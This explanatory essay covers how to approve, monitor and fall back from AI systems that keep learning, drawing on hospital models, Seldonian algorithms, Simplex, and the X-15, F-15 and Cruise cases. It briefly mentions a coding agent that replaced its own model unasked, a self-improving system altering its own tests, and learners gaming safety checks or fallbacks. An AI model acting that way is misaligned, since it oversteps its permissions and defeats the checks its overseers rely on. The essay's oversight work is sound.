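Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how models' errors change over time. They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, airline delays, hospital waiting times and share prices, making 128 combinations. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it at a random later date without retraining it. They then divided its later error by its initial error, so a result of 2 means the error doubled.

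Performance got worse with age in 91% of the combinations. The researchers had left out datasets with abrupt changes, so this happened even where an owner would have seen nothing alarming in the data. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after performing well for a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. The 91% includes declines of any size, so it does not mean that nearly all frozen models become useless.

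Vela and colleagues also warn of "evolving bias". In a model of hospital waiting times, a patient's age and gender could raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, depending on when the researchers trained the model. They present this as a form of ageing, but they compare models trained at different dates, so the result is better evidence that retraining can introduce a bias than that a frozen model develops one.

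*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used records of 409,307 emergency visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, between July 2018 and June 2024. The model estimates each child's chance of needing admission, and the sum of these estimates predicts how many beds the hospital will need that day. For example, three children with chances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 count as 1.2 beds. The researchers replayed five years of visits in chronological order, comparing nine retraining schedules with a model they never retrained.

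| Retraining | Average daily error, in beds |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 2.88 |
| Yearly | 4.08 |
| Never | 7.69 |

The frozen model's error rose from 2.73 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, when the hospital was admitting about 38 children a day from the emergency department. With weekly retraining, the error fell to about 1.8 beds. The frozen model mostly predicted too few admissions, so a hospital that relied on it would have prepared too few beds. The obvious risk is that children would have waited longer, though the study did not measure this.

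A common measure of quality would have hidden most of the decline. It is the chance that a model ranks a child who needed admission above one who did not, and for the frozen model it fell only from 85% to 80%. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found an even smaller difference on this measure in another set of hospital data. A model trained on visits from 2016 and 2017 averaged 87.5% over the next six years, compared with 89.3% for one retrained every six months. Yet the first model's average daily bed error in those years was 7.42, far above its error in training.

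These results count against freezing a model permanently, but not against freezing it briefly. Retraining in Perth every two months instead of every week added only 0.3 beds to the average daily error. Williams and colleagues found no significant difference between weekly and monthly retraining, so learning does not have to be fast, and a month is long enough to test an update properly.

Retraining can correct the hospital's model because the hospital finds out whether each child needed a bed, whatever the model predicted. The lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so retraining may repeat its model's mistakes.

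### How update approval works

Suppose the lender moves from weekly to monthly retraining and approves each update in six steps.

The lender first gathers the month's repayments and defaults, removes any errors it planted to test its staff, and sets some cases aside for testing. To learn about people its model rejects, it could also lend to a small random sample of them, although some would end up with debts they cannot pay.

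The lender then trains a candidate on a copy of the model while the old version stays in use. When training ends, it saves the candidate and allows no more changes, so that the version it tests is the version it releases. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds that a system that improves itself must not be able to alter the test, the test data or the record of past attempts. This would matter for a coding agent like the one in Irregular's experiment, which replaced its own model without being asked.

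The next step is to test the candidate on the cases set aside, known as *held-out* cases, which must not be used to choose the candidate. Suppose the lender trains 20 candidates that are all exactly as good as the current model, and luck moves each test score up or down by about 1 point. The candidate with the highest score will seem almost 2 points better than the current model, so the lender would replace a working model with one that is no better.

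In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) found that across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that looked better in testing were no better, or worse, on new data. These false improvements were most common among small gains. They made up 38% to 64% of the updates that appeared to gain half a point or less, compared with at most 4% of those that appeared to gain more than 2 points.

Sunaryono's remedy is to divide the data into three parts, choose a candidate update using two of them and test it on the third, then repeat this until each part has been used for testing. The program accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum. This reduced false improvements to 1.7% or less in every collection, and from 20% to none on 12 clinical tasks that used past patient records. Those tasks came from only six sources, so the clinical result is less certain than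 the others.

If the candidate passes, the lender runs it unseen beside the old version. Both models score every new application, but only the old one's recommendation counts. This *shadow run* tests the candidate on current applicants without putting any of them at risk. It also shows exactly where the two models disagree, and those are the only cases that can make one more accurate than the other. In Balachandran's notation,

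|Δ| ≤ B × ρ

where Δ is the difference in average error, ρ is the share of cases on which the models disagree, and B is the largest possible error on one case. For simple right-or-wrong decisions, B is 1. If the lender can tolerate a loss of 3 points and can establish that the models disagree on less than 3% of applications, it can accept the candidate's accuracy without checking a single answer.

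If they disagree more often, people need to check only a sample of the disagreements. In Balachandran's tests, people had to check a median of 327 answers this way, compared with 2,906 when they sampled from all cases. In 56% of the tests of harmless updates, nobody had to check anything. The method does not cover open-ended answers such as a chatbot's, because two answers can be worded differently and be equally good.

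The checking will be harder for the lender than these figures suggest, because it has to wait months for repayments and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can compare approval rates immediately, because these depend only on the models' recommendations. An update that changes the outcome for 1% of the majority and 2% of the minority can widen the approval gap by at most 3 percentage points.

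After the shadow run, the lender releases the candidate to perhaps 5% of applicants, chosen at random. This can reveal problems that depend on people's reactions, such as customers abandoning their applications or staff misreading a new kind of recommendation. It is a poor test of fairness because 5% of 400 weekly applicants is only 20 people, far too few to prove an approval gap. The lender also needs to choose its measures in advance, and it should not rely on one that the training rewarded, as OpenAI did with users' ratings of GPT-4o.

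Finally, the overseer accepts or rejects the candidate. If the evidence is unclear, she should reject the candidate and keep the old version in use. This also freezes the system, but only until she accepts a better candidate.

### How small losses and small risks add up

A lender can follow all six steps and still end up with a much worse model, because small losses in accuracy can add up. Suppose it accepts any update that is at most 1 percentage point less accurate than the version in use. A model that starts at 90% accuracy could fall to 80% after ten approved updates. The lender can prevent this by comparing each update with the original version, so that every update must be at least 89% accurate.

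This gradual decline is called *bio-creep*. The term comes from drug trials, where a new drug may pass if it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, the drugs can get steadily worse even though each one passes its trial.

The risk of a mistaken approval grows in a similar way. Suppose a developer proposes 20 harmful updates, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

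1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. Most developers propose useful updates as well, so the real risk is usually lower. But a learning system can propose thousands of updates, and a program that keeps trying until something passes is in effect searching for the test's mistakes.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated this on a small numerical problem. A program made 40 rounds of random changes to its settings and used a quick check on eight pairs of results to decide which ones to keep. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, it adopted at least one change that brought no improvement. Some of these changes did no harm, so the figure overstates the danger, but it gives a fair idea of how unreliable a quick check is when a system uses it repeatedly.

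The solution is to set one limit on the risk for the system's whole life and divide it among all the updates. Sun and colleagues give update number r a share of roughly

δᵣ = 6δ / (π²r²)

where δ is the total risk. With a total of 5%, the first update may have a 3% chance of passing wrongly, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. However many updates follow, the shares never add up to more than 5%. Rejected updates use up their share too, so a developer can't get a fresh start by trying again.

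Smaller shares require modestly more test cases, because under Hoeffding's inequality the number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/δᵣ. The 52nd update needs a little over three times as many cases as the first for the same margin of error.

The test cases must also be new for each update. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme example in which an update always passes because it copies a sound method's answers on every stored test case, but gets everything else wrong. A real system is unlikely to do this so perfectly, but a developer who adjusts the model after seeing each test's results will gradually move it in that direction.

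They tested their method on two AI analysts. One decided whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body the same way as a reference product, and the other decided whether a company should launch a new feature in its shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one change to the analyst in each of ten rounds. The analysts' false positive rates were supposed to stay at or below 5%. Under other methods of choosing updates, the rates reached 9.8% for the drug analyst and 18.3% for the app analyst. With the lifetime limit, both rates stayed below 5%, and the analysts kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that ideally chosen updates would have given them.

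The researchers could simulate as many drug studies as they liked, and they knew the right answer to each. The lender has to wait for real borrowers, so it may run out of new test cases while it still has many updates to check.

### Six approval policies compared

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the effects of different rules for accepting updates. The US regulator had already proposed letting makers of medical software agree future changes in advance. The simulated device sorts patients into those who have a disease and those who don't. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients it identifies, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears.

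An update counted as acceptable if it lowered neither measure by more than 5 points and improved at least one. The six policies differ mainly in which earlier versions they compare an update with:

- *Blind* accepts everything.
- *Reset* compares each update with the latest approved version.
- *Baseline* compares it with the first version.
- *BAC* compares it with every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals in any period of set length.
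- *BABR* does the same, but a clear improvement allows more risk later.
- *Fixed* accepts nothing after the first version.

In one simulation, the proposed models got slowly worse. Each was 2.5 points worse than the one before on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that fell alternated, so each proposal could look like a fair trade-off. In another simulation, the models improved at first and then alternately declined and recovered. The table gives the final specificity, and sensitivity was almost the same.

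| Policy | Slowly worsening updates | Rising and falling updates |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Not reported | 71.2% |
| Reset | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| BAC | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Fixed | 78.7% | 69.7% |

When the updates got slowly worse, comparing each one only with the latest version let small losses add up (bio-creep), and the device lost almost 7 points. Comparing with the first version prevented most of this loss. But it did badly when the models' performance rose and fell, because the first version was weak and an update much worse than the latest version could still beat it. Following the usual advice to compare with the original therefore protects the original standard but none of the progress since. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations because they required each update to be acceptable compared with all the approved versions.

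Cautious approval policies delay improvements when the updates are good. In a simulation where every proposed model was much better than the current one, all the policies that allowed updates ended at about 80% specificity. But average specificity over the simulation was 79.0% under Blind and 75.3% under the more cautious BAC. In a hospital, some patients would get a worse diagnosis while the better model was awaiting approval.

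The policies also rely on conditions staying much the same. When Feng and colleagues made the models' relative merits change repeatedly, BAC accepted updates that were better only for a while. Its average specificity was 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) takes up this problem, noting that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution over the whole period. This limitation matters because changing conditions are the main reason to let a system learn.

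Feng and colleagues suggest letting a program approve routine updates and having human experts carry out a full review every couple of years. Two years is too long for the lender, whose model went wrong within weeks. But the division of work seems sensible, and the lender could hold the full review every few months. It should also apply the approval policy to each group of applicants separately. Otherwise the model could get steadily worse for a small minority without much change in its overall accuracy.

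### Seldonian algorithms

All six policies compare a new version with old ones, but some limits should not depend on earlier versions. If the January model had an approval gap of 15 points, an update with a gap of 14 points would be an improvement but still unfair. Thomas and colleagues use the term *Seldonian algorithm* for one that instead tests each candidate against a fixed limit.

The person who sets the limit supplies two things. The first is a function g that measures undesirable behaviour, written so that any value above zero is a breach. The second is a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable chance that the algorithm will return a model in breach. The algorithm a, which turns data D into a model a(D), must then satisfy

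Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

For the lender, g could be the approval gap minus 5 points, and δ could be 5%. The probability applies to the algorithm, because any given model either breaches the limit or doesn't. The guarantee means that if the lender could repeat the whole process many times with fresh data, at most 5% of the runs would return a model in breach.

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses one part to choose a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test, then uses the other to calculate a cautious upper limit for g. If this limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the lender keeps its existing model.

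Suppose the candidate's measured gap is 2 points and the lender has 4,000 test cases from each group. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true gap could be up to 4.3 points larger, or 6.3 points, which is above the limit of 5, so the algorithm returns no solution. With 10,000 cases per group, the margin falls to 2.7 points and the upper limit to 4.7, so the same candidate passes.

With 4,000 cases per group, a fairness monitor that raises an alarm only when the data prove a breach would not flag this candidate. The Seldonian algorithm rejects it because the data don't prove that the gap is below 5. Requiring this proof is the right approach for an update, since the lender already has a model in use and loses little by waiting.

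#### Grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on records of 43,303 students in Brazil, using nine entrance exams to predict their average grades in the first three semesters of university. The three standard models predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%.

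In a second test, the algorithms predicted whether a student's grade average would be above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five. Two other methods designed for fairness each failed to meet at least one. With enough data, the Seldonian algorithms lost little accuracy, but with small samples they often returned no solution.

The third test used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm adjusted the formula for how much insulin to inject before a meal, and the constraint was that low blood sugar, which can be fatal, must not become more common or more severe. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar worse, even though its objective penalized it. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

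The researchers also tried a constraint on high blood sugar that no available change could improve the treatment without breaching. The algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. This is arguably the most useful result for an overseer, because a standard algorithm always returns something.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same test to a language model trained on people's judgments of its answers. The method uses data kept out of training to calculate an upper bound on the model's unsafe behaviour, and rejects the model if the bound is too high.

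#### Where the guarantee stops

The main limitation is that new data must resemble the old. The safety test measures the approval gap among past applicants. If a large employer closes and many more people from one group apply for loans, the true gap may exceed 5 points the following week, and the guarantee won't cover it. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle even slight changes in the data. The lender's own decisions can also change who applies, because people who expect a refusal stop applying. A monitor therefore has to keep checking the model after approval.

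The tolerance applies to one run of the algorithm. After k runs, the chance of returning at least one model in breach can be as high as k × δ. With weekly updates and a tolerance of 5%, this limit reaches 100% after 20 weeks, so it no longer guarantees anything. The lender could use a tolerance of 0.1%, which keeps the yearly risk to about 5%, or the shrinking shares that Sun and colleagues use. Either option requires more data.

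The guarantee also covers only the behaviour that g measures. Thomas and colleagues state that their method does not prevent harm that nobody thought of. "No Solution Found" is a safe answer only if there is an acceptable model to keep, and after a serious breach there may not be one.

### When the learning may start again

A freeze is the right first response to a serious breach because it stops further changes at once and does little harm if it lasts only a few weeks. The restored January version may not be safe, so the lender should test it on current applications, as it would any new candidate, and use it only if it passes.

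Before retraining starts again, the lender also has to change the approval procedure, because the old one let the fault through and would probably do so again. If the model learned to mark down certain postcodes, the lender can add a limit on the gap in loan approval rates to the tests and check that the faulty version from week 14 now fails. It also needs to examine the repayment records from weeks 9 to 14, since a model that refused most people from those postcodes will have left few records of them repaying.

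A freeze can easily become permanent if nobody has the job of ending it. The lender could schedule a review after two months, based on how slowly the frozen model in Perth got worse, but measuring how fast its own model gets worse would be better. If no candidate has passed by then, the lender has to compare the frozen model with whatever else could make the decisions, including its loan officers.

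## Handing control to a simpler fallback

The lender can take weeks to decide what should replace a faulty model, because its loan officers can deal with urgent applications in the meantime. A car at speed has only a fraction of a second, so its fallback has to be ready before anything goes wrong and take over without waiting for a person.

### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture*, which can make this kind of handover. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). The engineers wanted to install new control software safely without stopping the machine it controls, a use described in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998). Lui Sha, a member of the group, later set out the general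 principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001).

An *advanced controller* runs a Simplex system in normal conditions. It may be complicated, poorly understood or still learning. A *simple controller* does the same job less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the system within its safety limits under stated conditions. A *decision module* checks the situation at regular intervals and determines which controller's commands take effect.

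Under Simplex, the evidence for safety concerns the simple controller and the decision module, neither of which learns. The advanced controller can therefore change every night without making that evidence out of date. The argument for freezing a model was that learning replaces a tested version with an untested one, but Simplex doesn't require any proof about the advanced controller.

Sorting a list is a simple example of the principle. A fast, complicated program sorts numbers but sometimes makes mistakes. A short checking program confirms that the numbers are in order and that none are missing. If the check fails, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the original list again. The final list is always right, though it sometimes arrives late. The delay does little harm here, but a vehicle cannot repeat the last second, so its decision module has to switch to the fallback before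 the damage happens.

### When to switch

The *recoverable set* contains every situation from which the simple controller can still keep the system within its safety limits. It is smaller than the set of situations in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and 10 metres from a wall has not hit anything, but no braking system can stop it in time.

Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle towards an obstacle at 20 m/s. The simple controller only brakes, at 5 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v at deceleration b is v²/(2b), so the vehicle needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. But the decision module checks only every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the learned controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If the module lets the learned controller continue at 40.5 metres, the vehicle may be too close and too fast to stop in time by the next check.

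The module therefore has to assume the worst for one more cycle. With a for the acceleration and T for the time between checks, it can leave the learned controller in charge only if the distance to the obstacle is at least

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

In the next 0.1 seconds the vehicle can travel 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes another 40.80 metres. The switch must therefore come at about 42.8 metres, the sum of the two distances.

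| Time between checks | Braking | Distance at which to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5 m/s² | 42.8 m |
| 1 s | 5 m/s² | 69.4 m |
| 0.1 s | 3 m/s² | 70.0 m |

The last row could represent a wet road. If the engineers proved their result for a dry road, the module will switch at 42.8 metres and the vehicle will still be moving at about 12 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. The proof is still valid, but the dry road it assumes is not the road the vehicle is on. The module also has to measure distance and speed accurately, so if the distance sensor can be wrong by a metre, the engineers should add a metre to the switching distance.

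A learned controller can come to depend on the fallback. If it is rewarded for arriving quickly, it may learn to drive at full speed up to the 42.8-metre line and leave the braking to the simple controller. The passengers would be safe by this measure, but ordinary driving would now rely on the emergency system. The owner should count the handovers and treat a rise as a reason to stop the learning.

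Handing control back also needs a rule. If the learned controller resumes as soon as the distance passes 42.8 metres again, the two controllers could alternate several times a second. Engineers can require a larger distance before the learned controller resumes, or let a person decide, which seems wiser when nobody yet knows why the handover happened.

### Shielding a learner

Simplex takes control away from the learner, at least for a while, whereas a *shield* leaves the learner in control and blocks only its unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put a shield. A *preemptive* shield comes before the learner and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield comes after the learner and replaces an action if and only if it is unsafe. The fairness shields that can overrule a credit model are post-posed.

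The paper's water tank example shows why a shield must look ahead. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. If the tank contains 95 litres, opening the valve won't cause an overflow in the first two seconds, but the total could reach 101 litres by the end of the third. The shield must therefore forbid opening the valve when the tank contains more than 94 litres.

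*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state in general terms as one from which the controller has some strategy for staying in safe states for ever, whatever the environment does. This is stricter than the recoverable set in the braking example, where the obstacle stood still. If the obstacle could also move towards the vehicle at 10 m/s, 42.8 metres would not be nearly enough.

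Random chance complicates the definition, because on an icy surface no action may be completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore sets a threshold on probability. Its software automatically generates a model of a small grid world, and the shield relies on calculations made once, before training. In one world, the agent has to reach a goal along a slippery cliff without falling into lava, and the threshold applies to the lowest achievable probability of ever falling in. In another, the shield assumes that an opponent trying to catch the agent plays as well as possible.

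The paper counts it as a benefit that a shielded agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error to avoid the opponent. This helps during training, when an unshielded agent would get caught many times. But an agent that never had to avoid the opponent may not know how, so its owner can't safely remove the shield later. The test worlds also have only a few dozen squares and rules the software can read, so although they demonstrate the method well, they are weak evidence about how it would work for a robot in a crowded kitchen.

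### The aviation standard

Aircraft makers usually rely on *design-time assurance*, showing before release that every piece of software does what it should. A neural network that keeps learning in flight is hard to check this way, because learning will change it after release.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, sets out *run-time assurance* as an alternative for complex functions in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). It uses the same basic arrangement as Simplex. The standard also covers off-the-shelf commercial functions whose makers, according to its introduction, did not follow traditional aerospace standards and processes. The first version, from 2017, was for unmanned aircraft only, but the 2021 title drops that restriction. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation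 Administration, have described the reasoning behind the revision.

*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), from the aircraft-electronics company Collins Aerospace, applies the 2017 standard to learned components. The company accepts that such a component "may still contain surprises" and relies on the surrounding architecture to keep them from affecting safety. This is a sensible aim, but the case for safety then depends on proving that the monitor and the fallback work. Two NASA programmes, both older than the standard, show how much can go wrong with them.

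### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew between 1959 and 1968. Its control system steadied it by moving the tail surfaces to counter unwanted rotation. Engineers call the strength of this correction the *gain*. The gain has to be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain in denser air makes the aircraft overcorrect and shake.

On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third had a controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its own. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the aircraft was on the verge of oscillating, then kept the oscillation below a set size. The MH-96 was a very primitive learner, adjusting one number for each axis of rotation, but it did change its own behaviour in response to flight conditions.

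Pilots liked the system, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. Over 65 flights it had only two lasting faults that affected its performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. But it could also work against the pilot. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) recounts how, in 1962, Neil Armstrong pushed the stick forward while an automatic mode opposed him, and he strayed far from his planned course.

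On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 to 266,000 feet (81 km). *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight from telemetry. One minute after launch, an experiment that nobody had tested for such conditions caused an electrical disturbance. Adams reported warning lights and the loss of two of his dampers, while ground control kept telling him he looked good. The aircraft drifted off its heading. At 10:34:01 he radioed that he was in a spin.

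Adams came out of the spin 29 seconds later, upside down in a steep dive. According to *Michael J. Adams*, a biography on NASA's website, he still had a good chance of landing. But seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed a crew member in a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

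NASA had seen the mechanism on two earlier flights. The controller measured a small oscillation to detect whether its gain was too high. Very large commands swamped that signal, so the controller raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The same tail surfaces also controlled both pitch and roll, so either one could use all the available movement and leave none for the other.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, offer a different explanation. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and found that the MH-96's gains could not compensate, whereas a modern adaptive controller recovered. They conclude that with today's methods every X-15 flight would have been safe. That conclusion is too strong, because the 80% was their own assumption and their simulated aircraft, unlike the real one,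 never came out of the spin. The simulation does suggest that the fault lay in this particular controller rather than in adaptation itself.

The MH-96 had a partial fallback. Channels with a fixed gain ran in parallel with the adaptive ones, so the total gain could not drop below a useful minimum if the adaptive part failed. These channels could not correct a gain that was too high, so in that case the pilot had to disengage the system by hand. Adams was supposed to do this when he switched to manual control at 10:33:05, but Barshi and colleagues find that he forgot, under an extremely heavy workload. They think disengaging it then would probably have prevented the oscillation.

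The oscillation began a minute and a half later, and it is less clear that switching off the control system at that point would have saved him. NASA considered a successful return from high altitude unlikely without the system's help. In Simplex terms, the aircraft may already have left the recoverable set of its simplest controller, and no program was checking whether it had.

### NASA's F-15

About forty years later, NASA put a learning neural network into a modified F-15 fighter. The network was meant to help a pilot control the plane after damage by learning in flight how the damage had changed the way the aircraft handled. It adjusted its weights in proportion to the difference between the aircraft's intended and actual responses, while another term in the formula restrained the weights' growth.

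*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, reports that the network ran on a single processor with no backup. This was cheaper, but it meant that one fault could cause a false command. The worst case was a *hardover*, in which a control surface moves quickly to an extreme position and stays there. The conventional flight computers, which had fourfold redundancy, therefore stayed in place and could disconnect the network at any time.

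At first they did so when the aircraft left a permitted range. The pilot could choose between two sets of limits, which included these:

| Quantity | Narrow limits | Wide limits |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Sideways acceleration | ±0.5 g | ±1 g |
| Roll rate | ±75° per second | ±300° per second |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 ft | 15,000 to 35,000 ft |

Before the flights, the engineers inserted a hardover that pitched the nose up. The monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. This is the same mistake as braking at 40 metres, since the monitor checked whether a limit had been crossed instead of whether there was still time to stay within it. In a roll test, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit, though the engineers judged the aircraft's response unacceptable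 too.

They then added a *floating limiter*, which monitored the network's commands instead of the aircraft's movements. It placed a window around the current command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move, but the window moved slowly, so a command that kept going in one direction soon reached the edge. The limiter then slowed the command to the speed of the window, turned off the network's learning, and started a timer. If the command was still at the edge after a tenth of a second for pitch, or a quarter of a second for roll and yaw, the conventional controls took over. With this limiter, the same hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

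The order of these steps is worth copying. Stopping the learning disrupts little, so the limiter did it at the first sign of trouble and made the full handover only if the trouble lasted. Parliament's draft had no such stages. The press release referred to disabling the learning, and the article referred to disabling the function. The F-15 did both, in that order, within a quarter of a second.

Larson and colleagues also varied the timing of the fault. For a 20-second manoeuvre, they ran 40 simulations, with the hardover half a second later each time. If any run put more than 80% of the design load on the airframe, they did not fly the manoeuvre unless further analysis cleared it. In some simulations with severe damage, the limiter proved "too efficient" and disconnected the network almost as soon as it engaged. A tight limit is most likely to disconnect a learner in the unusual situations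 it was meant to handle. The engineers partly solved this by using wider limits just after a failure and different ones once it had settled.

With one tail surface deliberately locked in flight, the aircraft behaved much as the simulator had predicted. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a harsher test in which the aircraft suddenly became less stable. These were research flights at safe altitudes, with expert pilots and a control room watching the weights on a screen. They show that the arrangement can work under close supervision, but not that it would work in an airliner.

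### What counts as a safe state

Both aircraft needed something to go back to. A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without unacceptable risk to people. Duration matters because a condition that is safe for ten seconds may not be safe for an hour.

| What the system does | Engineers' usual term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stops safely | Fail-safe | A lift that halts with its brakes on |
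| Continues at reduced capability | Graceful degradation | The F-15 on its conventional controls |
| Continues in full on a backup | Fail-operational | The X-15's paired control channels, either of which could do the work |

An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it needs at least reduced capability until it lands. A full backup protects against broken parts, which fail at different times, but it is of limited use against learned faults. If two copies of a network learn from the same flight, they will probably learn the same mistake, and the backup will fail along with the original.

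Two general standards deal with these questions outside aviation. IEEE 7009, from the engineers' association IEEE, covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers the controllability of automated AI systems, and treats the transfer of control as a process with its own drawbacks and uncertainties. A crash in San Francisco showed why this view is more useful than thinking of the transfer as flipping a switch.

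#### The Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

The taxi's second movement was a fallback, though the taxi was not learning in use. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, explains that Cruise had programmed its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a collision, which meant leaving the traffic lane. The term means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily one that minimizes it. The taxi was stationary for about a twentieth of a second before it set off, and it was already moving when remote staff connected, within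 five seconds of the impact.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, found no broken hardware or software. It did find that the taxi had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car hit her, and was wrong about its own position (Carrier Management, 2024). The taxi treated the crash as a side impact. A decision module can choose the right fallback only if the system has correctly identified what happened, and sensors are least reliable during a collision.

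Another, cruder fallback ended the dragging. The woman's body made a wheel spin, and the car detected that it was not moving normally and slowed to a stop. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The cruder fallback worked better because it did not depend on understanding the scene.

Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote staff, and not move until it has established where everyone is, including anyone underneath it. He suspects that Cruise chose to have its cars move at once because of earlier complaints about them blocking traffic. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars, and Krisher (2023) reported that the new software would keep them stationary in similar cases. Staying put is better in those cases, but no single rule fits every crash. A car that stops on a railway crossing has to move, which is one reason to have a person available within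 seconds.

### Safe states where nothing moves

Applicants still need answers when a credit model stops making decisions, so stopping it is not always a safe state. Suppose 400 people apply each week and the lender's officers have time to review 180 applications. The backlog grows by 220 a week and reaches 880 after four weeks. A short pause may be harmless, but someone who needs the money for a deposit could lose the flat. Refusing everyone would be quick but unfair, and approving everyone would leave many people with debts they can't repay.

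A fixed scorecard can help by deciding the clearest 240 applications each week, which leaves the officers a manageable 160. The lender can operate at this reduced capability for months. The scorecard is simple enough to check completely, but it may still be unfair, so the lender should measure its approval gap before relying on it. Credit also has an advantage over driving because the lender can reopen many refusals afterwards, provided it keeps the records and contacts people while a loan would still be useful.

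A drug dose is more like a moving car, because injected insulin can't be taken back and keeps lowering blood sugar, just as a car keeps moving after the driver brakes. Suppose a device doses a patient whose blood sugar is 8 mmol/L and should not fall below 4. Insulin already in the body will lower it by 3, to 5. One more unit would lower it by another 2, to 3, so the device has to withhold that unit now, even though 8 is not dangerously low.

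Withholding all insulin would not be safe either, because a person with type 1 diabetes makes almost none and can become dangerously ill within a day without it. A better fallback is a steady background dose that a doctor has set in advance, along with an alarm. The patient's needs can change after the doctor sets the dose, so this fallback is safe for hours or days but not for months.

Shutting down a chatbot while someone is using it to talk about suicide could leave that person alone in a crisis. Disconnecting its memory could also do harm, since the chatbot might lose the user's statement from an hour earlier that she had taken pills. A reasonable fallback would keep the conversation open, send a fixed message that clinicians have approved, give a helpline number and bring in a trained person who can read the earlier messages.

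Clinicians can read every sentence such a fallback can send, which no one can do for a language model, but they cannot prove how the user will respond. If the trained person takes 20 minutes to arrive, the fixed messages have to fill that time, and someone in distress may take the third identical reply to mean that nobody is there. The company should therefore have trained staff in place for the handover before relying on it.

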